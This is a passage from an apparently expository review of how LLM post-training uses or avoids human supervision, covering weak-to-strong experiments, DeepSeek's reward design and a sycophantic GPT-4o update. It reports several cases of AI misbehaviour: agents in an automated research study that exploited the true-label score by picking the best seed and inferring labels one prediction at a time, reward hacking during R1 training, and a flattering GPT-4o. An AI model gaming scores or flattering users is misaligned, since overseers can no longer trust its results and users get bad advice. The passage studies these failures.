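2. A program computes a margin for each pair, which is the reward model's score for GPT-4o's choice minus its score for the other answer. Scores of 2.1 and 0.4 give a margin of 1.7, while scores of 0.3 and 0.9 give −0.6.
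3. People relabel pairs with low margins, where GPT-4o's choice doesn't fit the pattern of its other choices. The program simply reverses the choices with the most negative margins.
4. A new reward model trains on the pairs with high margins and on several copies of each human label, and the process repeats from step 2.

The researchers ran this on a quarter of each dataset and used the final reward model to label the rest. On HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons for training helpful and harmless assistants, human labels for 6% of the full dataset raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. Compared with labelling randomly chosen pairs, the gain in accuracy per label was 15.9 times as large on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. These accuracies are far above the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers, so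 the human labels were probably more consistent than human preferences usually are.

Without human labels, five rounds of the same procedure raised accuracy on HH-RLHF only from 75.0% to 75.7%. Adding human labels without duplicating them or removing doubtful pairs barely changed the result, at 75.8%. The full method reached 87.7%. A few correct labels apparently have little effect if many more wrong ones remain in the training data.

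Xu and colleagues then trained language models with DPO on the finished datasets, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared their answers with those of the starting model. The models trained with targeted labels did better throughout than those trained with human labels. The researchers attribute this to noise in the human data. Their reward model had reduced this noise by relabelling the whole dataset, and a fairer comparison would have treated the full set of human labels in the same way.

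RLTHF reduces human work but still relies on outside supervision from GPT-4o's labels. Those labels were nearly sufficient for summaries but useless for HH-RLHF, so the value of a human label depends heavily on what the judge model already labels correctly.

### Some answers from a stronger model

In cross-improvement, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the answers a model had selected for itself with answers from a stronger model. In their equations, adding a fraction $\eta_t$ of the outside data in epoch $t$ divides the verifier's uncertainty by $1+\gamma\eta_t$, where $\gamma$ is the strength of the effect. The final result then depends approximately on the sum of the fractions, so the timing of the data should hardly matter.

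To test this, they added answers from DeepSeek-V3 either all at once, in the first or eighth epoch, or evenly throughout training. On MATH, self-training alone brought Phi-4-mini to 45.1% and Llama-3.2-3B to 49.2%. Adding outside answers brought them to 46.2% and 52.5%, averaged over the three schedules. On grade-school problems, the outside answers raised Phi-4-mini's score by 0.1 points and lowered Llama's by 0.8. DeepSeek-V3 itself solved 91% of those problems, barely more than the 89% that both models reached by self-training. All these scores were measured on the training questions.

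The claim about timing is only roughly true. Llama reached 53.5% on MATH with early data and 51.3% with late data. That 2.2-point difference is two thirds as large as the average benefit of having the data. Each question kept its DeepSeek answer for the rest of the run, so early data also had more time to affect training.

The table gives the share of the supervised gain that each experiment recovered. For RLTHF, the scores are win rates against the starting model, so the starting model itself would score 50%.

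| Experiment | Outside supervision kept | Use | Start | Result | Fully supervised | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Zero, 4B | No examples | None | 41.9 | 48.2 | 54.3 | 51% |
| R-Few, 4B | 1% of examples | Writing questions, training solver | 41.9 | 49.9 | 54.3 | 65% |
| R-Few, 4B | 5% of examples | Writing questions, training solver | 41.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 | 71% |
| R-Zero, 8B | No examples | None | 49.9 | 53.7 | 56.0 | 62% |
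| R-Few, 8B | 1% of examples | Writing questions, training solver | 49.9 | 55.1 | 56.0 | 85% |
| R-Few, 8B | 5% of examples | Writing questions, training solver | 49.9 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 111% |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4o labels only | Preference labels | 50.0 | 49.2 | 55.7 | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | GPT-4o and 6% human labels | Relabelling random pairs | 50.0 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 44% |
| HH-RLHF (RLTHF) | GPT-4o and 6% human labels | Relabelling doubtful pairs | 50.0 | 58.1 | 55.7 | 142% |
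| TL;DR | GPT-4o labels only | Preference labels | 50.0 | 59.2 | 60.2 | 90% |
| TL;DR | GPT-4o and 7% human labels | Relabelling random pairs | 50.0 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 96% |
| TL;DR (RLTHF) | GPT-4o and 7% human labels | Relabelling doubtful pairs | 50.0 | 62.3 | 60.2 | 121% |
| Cross-improvement, Phi-4-mini on MATH | Some DeepSeek-V3 answers | Training answers | 30.3 | 46.2 | No such run | Unknown |
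| Cross-improvement, Llama-3.2-3B on MATH | Some DeepSeek-V3 answers | Training answers | 36.0 | 52.5 | No such run | Unknown |

### Reference solutions for the checker

Outside supervision can also improve the model's checking. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) used a loop in which a generator writes a solution, a checker accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the generator revises it, for up to 20 rounds. A model often misses the flaw in a plausible solution, such as a forgotten boundary case, but can find it by comparing the solution with a correct one.

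They therefore used self-distillation to train the checker to give such feedback without the reference solution. A further reward went to correct verdicts.

Wu and Raghunathan tested Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems that it had solved at least once but in fewer than 20% of attempts. Accuracy after the last round was 27.4% with a trained checker and 20.6% with an untrained one. On science questions that the model had never solved in the sampled attempts, accuracy was 21.0% with a trained checker and 2.1% with an untrained one. When a trained 4B checker replaced the 8B one, the 8B generator's accuracy on the mathematics problems was nearly as high, at 26.4%.

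They also trained the generator inside the loop, starting from a copy that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer key. More of the same training gave no further gain. Training with the checker's feedback raised accuracy on first attempts, without any checker present, from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. The next table combines the two groups and includes other uses of the reference solutions:

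| Further training of the generator | Use of reference solutions | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop with an untrained checker | None | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Completing half-finished reference solutions | Generator | 29.1% | 38.5% |
| In the loop with a trained checker | Checker | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Every row still uses the answer key to reward the generator, so the method makes better use of outside supervision but still needs it. Most of the gain did not need the reference solutions. The loop with an untrained checker produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on first attempts and 9.0 of the 12.9 gained after 20 rounds. Training the checker added 1.4 points on first attempts, a small difference for a test of about 300 problems.

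Using reference solutions in the checker improved scores more than using them in the generator, by 2.1 points on first attempts and 4.8 after 20 rounds. But the generator that completed reference solutions had not practiced revising its work, and practice with an untrained checker helped slightly more than the reference solutions did. A cleaner test would give both generators the same practice.

### Weak supervisors and stronger students

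For some tasks, the only available supervisor is less capable than the model in training. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, devised an experiment for this case at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, and another copy of the larger model on true labels as a ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

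$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak supervisor's score}}.$$

The PGR differs from the share of the supervised gain because it measures improvement from the supervisor's score instead of the student's own score before training. If the supervisor scores 60%, the trained student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 50%. If the student could already score 65% before training, its share of the supervised gain would be 5/15, or 33%.

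When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% with an extra loss term that rewarded confident predictions. Results were much worse for reward models trained on ChatGPT preference data, and no method worked consistently on every kind of task.

A student can beat its supervisor if the two know different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses this to explain how a student with 60% accuracy could reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70%. In *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the errors the student fails to correct depend on how the two models' internal representations overlap. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor's confidence should match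 its accuracy, and that long training makes the student copy the supervisor's errors.

According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a less accurate supervisor can be better for a student than the most accurate one, because the student filters out some of its supervisors' errors and inherits others. Identifying the best supervisor requires some clean labels.

Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, select the labels instead. A small network reads the weak model's internal activations and estimates whether each of its labels is correct, and the student trains only on the labels with the highest estimates. The shares below use the student's own starting score, like the share of the supervised gain:

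| Task | Random weak labels | Selected weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 12–91% | 93–114% |
| Competition mathematics | 73–85% | 89–93% |
| Chess puzzles | 70–96% | 76–110% |

The mathematics results all come from Qwen students, which can improve even with random rewards, so the high shares for unselected labels are not surprising. In chess, the shares above 100% come mainly from the choice of puzzles. Qwen3-14B solved 39.9% of the test puzzles after training on random puzzles with true labels. After training on the selected puzzles, it solved 43.6% with true labels and 44.1% with weak labels. About 95% of the selected weak labels were correct, and a chess engine rated many of the supposedly wrong moves above the official answers.

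The small network needs labelled training data. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on a different set of multiple-choice questions, on easier mathematics problems and on other chess puzzles. It became unreliable when they moved it between formats, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess. The method therefore suits a developer who has plenty of labels for a similar task.

### AI agents that search for better methods

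In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could improve on human methods for this problem. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then spent five days designing and running their own experiments in parallel and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

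One of their methods combines the untrained student's own preferences with an estimate of when the supervisor is likely to be wrong to produce corrected labels. It trains the student on these labels, then repeats the correction with the improved student. Another method keeps only the examples whose weak labels match those of examples with similar internal representations in the student.

The students never trained on true labels, but the search used them extensively. Agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and see the performance gap recovered (PGR), computed from the true labels. Some trained many versions with different random seeds and kept the one that scored best. Others changed one uncertain prediction at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. The researchers disqualified the cheating they detected, but even honest use of the scores was outside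 supervision, because a developer without labels could not have run this search.

Tests on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method achieved a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 in checking mathematics and 0.47 in checking code. The second-best achieved 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in code. When Wen and colleagues tried the method based on corrected labels with Claude Sonnet 4 on production data, it gained only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that asking for the model's preferences in a better way might have helped. In later work, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks of failures such as deception, so the agents again had an outside measure of success.

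### People as the weak supervisor

Researchers run weak-to-strong experiments to learn whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves. The experiments show that flawed labels can bring out abilities beyond the supervisor's own, and they let researchers compare methods on questions with known answers. How well the results apply to human supervisors depends on whether people make the same kinds of mistakes as small models.

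Burns and colleagues give a reason to expect that experiments in which a small model supervises a large one are easier than the real problem, in which humans supervise. The large model has read an enormous amount of human writing and can probably predict human mistakes, but it has had little reason to learn the mistakes of a particular small model. If most people approve of a confident argument with a subtle flaw, their labels will be wrong in a consistent way that the large model could easily learn, and it might then learn to predict human approval instead of correctness. It would have more trouble imitating a small model's odder errors.

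The experiments may also be too easy because the student's training text includes examples of people doing the same tasks well. Abilities beyond any human's would have no such examples and could be harder to bring out. But if students learn most from supervisors whose knowledge differs from their own, people may be better supervisors than small language models, which learned from much the same text as the student.

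The studies above all used models as the weak supervisors. A more direct test would collect labels from people who know little about a subject, train a strong model on those labels, and compare its answers with those of experts. Burns and colleagues suggest schoolchildren as the labelers.

### Where to spend an hour of human work

A developer who can afford only a little human work could spend it on writing tasks, labelling answers, checking the model that acts as judge, or testing the result. The studies compare some ways of doing each job:

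| Use of human work | Comparison made | Comparison missing from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | More human examples against fewer, in R-Few | Examples used only to guide the proposer, or only to train the solver |
| Labelling answers | Doubtful pairs against random pairs, in RLTHF; hard puzzles against easy ones, in the Knights and Knaves experiments | Labels against new tasks for the same hours of work |
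| Checking the judge | Reference solutions for the checker against reference solutions for the generator | Correcting the judge against labelling more answers |
| Testing | About 170 labelled problems for early stopping against a run without it | The same 170 problems added to the training data |

None of these experiments compares two different uses of the same number of human hours. The experiment with reference solutions comes closest, but it holds the solutions constant and does not report how long people would need to write them.

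A rough calculation suggests that an expert's first hour is better spent checking the judge than labelling training data. At a minute per label, an hour yields 60 labels, which would make little difference to a training set of tens of thousands. If the expert instead checks 60 of the judge's verdicts and agrees with 80%, the standard error is about 5 points. That is too imprecise to distinguish 80% accuracy from 75%, but it is easily enough to detect a judge that is guessing between two answers, which could spoil the whole run. RLTHF includes a similar check before the main labelling begins. People review fewer than 0.1% of the pairs, chosen from those that GPT-4o should find easy, and widespread disagreement would mean rewriting its instructions.

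If more hours of human work are available, the evidence best supports spending them on targeted labelling, at least where the judge makes many mistakes that people can correct. The value of having people write tasks is harder to assess because the work varies so much. An hour may be enough to write several simple questions, but probably not one of the elaborate tasks that developers buy for $200 or more.

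## What developers of released models report

Most of the experiments so far used fairly small models. The models that people use are much larger and are trained for longer, and their developers describe in technical reports which kinds of supervision they kept. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: rewards from rules alone

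DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length without any demonstrations. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters, using GRPO with two equally weighted rewards. One rewarded correct final answers or code that passed its tests, and the other rewarded putting the reasoning and the final answer in separate, marked sections. The researchers didn't use learned reward models for reasoning because they had seen models hack such reward models in large training runs.

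Training lasted 10,400 steps. In each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so a program judged about 5.3 million answers. Human judgments of them would have cost $5.3 million at $1 each. The GPU time cost about $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

R1-Zero's best-known result is its rise from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 during training. A majority vote over 64 answers raised the final score to 86.7%. DeepSeek removed training text that overlapped with the tests, but Guo and colleagues acknowledge that reworded copies of older problems could have remained. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on CNMO 2024 is better evidence of its ability, because that Chinese mathematics olympiad was held after the base model's pre-training data ended.

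The rules depended on much earlier human work. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning questions for reinforcement learning, all with answers or tests that a program could apply. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was too hard to determine. For some programming problems the official tests weren't public, so an earlier DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests. The developers dropped tests that known correct solutions failed, and kept tests that caught known incorrect solutions. The base model was also trained on web pages containing many answers by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned from a stronger model indirectly.

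R1-Zero was a poor assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and switched between English and Chinese. It followed the instructions in only 46.6% of the prompts on IF-Eval, which tests precise instructions about format.

### What DeepSeek added for R1

The released model, DeepSeek-R1, went through four further stages:

1. R1-Zero solved thousands of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable solutions. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model then trained on these examples.
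2. Reinforcement learning followed, with the same rules as before and a reward for the share of words in the right language.
3. The resulting model wrote about 600,000 correct reasoning examples. DeepSeek added 200,000 examples of writing, translation, factual questions and other tasks, many of them from DeepSeek-V3's training data, and fine-tuned the base model on the full set.
4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined the rules with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

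Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage:

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
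| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The extra supervision made the model far better at following instructions, editing code and answering open-ended questions. It did little for reasoning, and R1 scored below R1-Zero on the olympiad and on science questions. R1's own training used 41,000 GPU hours and R1-Zero's used 101,000, so the differences in scores may not come from supervision alone. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language but slightly lowered coding scores.

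R1's AlpacaEval score rose most in the last stage, when DeepSeek introduced preference rewards. The helpfulness preferences came from DeepSeek-V3 rather than people. It judged each pair of answers four times in random order, and the developers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner and similar lengths. These judgments used the prompt format of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which R1's score then rose from 75.6 to 92.3, so some of that rise may come from training towards the benchmark's own criteria. This is a less likely explanation for R1's ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models and vote. In January 2025, R1 tied with OpenAI's o1 for first place there, after an adjustment for style.

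DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. For tasks without a reliable reward, it therefore relied on human-annotated examples and kept reinforcement learning short.

### Models that judge proofs and prose

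DeepSeek returned to proofs later that year. A model can reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and a proof often has no final number to check. Models trained on final answers tend to rate their own proofs as valid even when the flaws are obvious, so they have almost no generation-verification gap to learn from.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, created such a gap with human grading. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete proof got 1, a sound proof with small errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. They then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score. If the expert's score was $s$ and the verifier's was $s'$, the verifier earned

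$$R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

A verifier could still earn this reward by giving a bad proof the right score and reporting faults that didn't exist. Experts therefore also graded the verifier's reports, and a second model, the meta-verifier, learned from those grades to check whether the reported faults were real. Training then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The reports' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier assigned those scores, and the verifier had been trained to raise them.

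The proof writer had to assess its own work as well. It received

$$R=0.76\,R_{\text{proof}}+0.24\,R_{\text{self}},$$

where $R_{\text{proof}}$ is the verifier's score and $R_{\text{self}}$ rewards an accurate self-assessment. A worthless proof earns nothing if the writer calls it perfect, but it earns up to 0.24 if the writer correctly explains why it fails. A proof worth 0.5 earns up to 0.62 with an honest assessment and at most 0.50 if the writer claims full marks.

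As the proofs improved, their mistakes became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues had the verifier examine each new proof many times and the meta-verifier check every fault it reported. A proof received the lowest score any report gave it if enough of the reports with that score held up, and a score of 1 if no reported fault held up. Unclear cases were sent to experts or dropped from the dataset. This procedure completely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training.

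The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. Producing the proofs took a great deal of computation, starting with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 checks of each proof. The study reports that the automatic labels agreed well with experts but doesn't give a rate. It shows that a training loop started with human grading can continue for two rounds without it. Because no run kept human labels to the end, the study doesn't show how the switch to automatic labels affected quality.

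Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, using the model's own judgments on open-ended tasks. According to Moonshot's report, K2 acts as a critic that uses written rubrics to compare pairs of its own answers. The critic first learns from preference data. During reinforcement learning, Moonshot keeps updating it with results from tasks that a program can check, so that it keeps up with the model it judges.

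This assumes that getting better at judging mathematics or code makes a model better at judging prose. The URPO experiments raise some doubt about that, because a base model became a good judge only when its training included preference data. K2's critic had preference data from the start, so training on checkable tasks may be enough to maintain a model's ability to judge, even if it can't produce that ability.

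### Distillation for smaller models

A developer with a strong model can use it to train its smaller ones. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a rare direct comparison of this approach with reinforcement learning. Alibaba's Qwen team began with an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from larger models' answers, and then trained one copy by each method:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
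|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | Not counted |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation. At $2 per GPU hour, it would cost $3,600 instead of about $36,000. The $3,600 excludes the cost of training the teacher, which Alibaba wanted to release anyway.

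The Qwen team also argues that a teacher lets the student solve problems it could not solve before. Reinforcement learning left the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts unchanged, at 90.0% and 83.3% on the two competitions, while distillation raised it to 93.3% and 86.7%. Each competition has only 30 problems, so the gain is one problem in each, and the evidence for new abilities is much weaker than the evidence for cheaper training.

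Alibaba used the method again for the small models in its next vision-language family. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases, in which students first imitate their teachers' answers, then write their own answers and learn to match the teachers' probabilities on them. For reinforcement learning, the developers chose tasks that rules or a code interpreter could check. They also discarded any image question that an early version of their largest model got wrong in all 16 attempts.

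### Released models in 2026

By 2026, developers had extended distillation to their largest models, which have no stronger teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. Each first learned from high-quality examples in its field, then trained with GRPO using reward models designed for that field. One general model then learned from all the specialists by on-policy distillation. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026), and used the same approach to train it.

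In their survey of post-training, Zhao and colleagues call this use of distillation "behavioral consolidation" because it carries skills from one stage or model to another. Outside supervision still enters through the specialists' examples and rewards.

The table divides supervision into the same four parts as the comparison of methods at the start. A dash means there is no entry and does not imply that the developer withheld the information.

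| Model | Tasks | Answers | Judgments | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | People and programs | The model itself | Program | Answer keys and tests |
| DeepSeek-R1 | People and programs | R1-Zero, DeepSeek-V3, human editors and the model itself | Program, and reward models trained on DeepSeek-V3's preferences and safety labels | Answer keys, tests, a judging prompt and safety guidelines |
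| DeepSeekMath-V2 | People | The model itself | Models trained on experts' grades | Written rubrics |
| Kimi K2 | – | The model itself | Program, or the model as critic | Tests and written rubrics |
| Small Qwen3 models | – | Larger models, then the model itself | Larger models, token by token | Larger models |
| DeepSeek-V4 | – | Examples for each field, then the model itself | Reward models for the specialists, then specialists, token by token | Criteria for each field |
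| Kimi K3 | – | The model itself | Nine specialists, token by token | – |
| Gemma 4 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives few details about post-training, even though anyone can download the model's weights. It describes the process as similar to Gemma 3's, with an added mode for reasoning before answering. It also lists what the developers filtered out, including toxic outputs, duplicates and examples in which a model misidentifies itself. Filtering out misidentification would make sense if some of the data came from other models, but the report doesn't give the sources.

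The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 is clearly better than Gemma 3 27B, but their scores don't isolate the effect of supervision. Gemma 4 solved 89.2% of the problems on AIME 2026, compared with 20.8% for Gemma 3. Its rating on Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, was 85 points higher, which corresponds to winning about 62% of direct comparisons judged by people. However, the models differ in architecture, pre-training and reasoning mode as well as in post-training, and Google DeepMind published no training run that changes only the supervision.

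Almost none of these reports show how the same model would have turned out with, say, half the human labels, because a developer that has found a good recipe has little reason to spend a second large training run finding out. Developers also choose what to describe, and failed attempts to do without human work are less likely to appear than successful ones. DeepSeek's account of reward hacking in R1 is a useful exception.

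Closed developers publish even fewer figures. OpenAI disclosed the number of contractors and prompts behind InstructGPT in 2022, but a year later its GPT-4 report left out the training method and how the dataset was built. Some evidence comes from other sources. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all buy expert work from Mercor, and in 2025 Anthropic had production-grade human preference labels to compare with Claude's own. This shows that the companies still wanted human supervision, but not what share of their models' training it provides.

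### Post-training as massive supervised learning

*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (Hassid, Adi and Schwartz, 2026) argues that developers have not moved away from supervision. When a new benchmark appears, developers collect or generate similar examples, build similar practice tasks, and train until the model does well. Post-training now uses up to hundreds of billions of tokens, about as many as GPT-3's entire pre-training. In the paper's view, the field has returned to the approach of the late 2010s, when researchers pre-trained a model and then fitted it to each test.

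To see how much post-training can do alone, they fine-tuned models that had never been pre-trained. They took the design of Qwen2.5 at four sizes and started either from random weights, from a brief pre-training on 10 billion tokens, or from Qwen's full pre-training on 18 trillion. Each model then trained on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions in either mathematics or programming. The results for the largest size, 14 billion parameters, were:

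| Training | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pre-training, no fine-tuning | 13.6 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
| Fine-tuning from random weights | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| Brief pre-training, then fine-tuning | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Full pre-training, then fine-tuning | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

The scores in the first row are misleadingly low because the base model often failed to give its answer in the required format. With more lenient marking, it scored 56.5% on MATH-500 but still only 4.3% on competition mathematics. The brief pre-training used less than a thousandth of the usual data but closed 84% of the remaining gap in competition mathematics and 31% in programming. It didn't help every model, and the smallest one did worse with it.

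These results contradict the strongest form of the elicitation view, in which post-training only draws out what pre-training put in, because the random starting weights contained nothing to draw out. But the experiment shows only that the examples are enough to teach the skill. In a pre-trained model, the same examples may still mainly draw out existing abilities, and the fully pre-trained models did learn faster.

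The skills were also narrow. Models trained from random weights on either mathematics or programming could not do the other. The fully pre-trained models showed similar failures after fine-tuning on only one subject. Hassid and colleagues add that they tested only supervised fine-tuning, and only on two subjects that need little knowledge of the world. Reinforcement learning could not have started from random weights, because the model would never have produced a correct answer to reward.

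Hassid and colleagues count reinforcement learning as supervised too, since its rewards rely on annotated data. That is true of rewards based on answer keys and tests, but the amount of supervision differs greatly. Their mathematics models learned from about 3.2 million written solutions, whereas training R1-Zero required only a way to check its final answers. This was enough because pre-training had already made some correct answers likely. Hassid and colleagues replaced pre-training with far more supervision, most of it originally written by stronger models.

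### A model that pleased its users too much

Human feedback can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In an account published that May, OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings came from people who had no labelling instructions, and many of them evidently liked being agreed with. A user who clicks thumbs-up on a flattering answer is honestly reporting that it was pleasant, not judging whether it was good advice.

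OpenAI's tests before the release didn't catch the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results and released the update.
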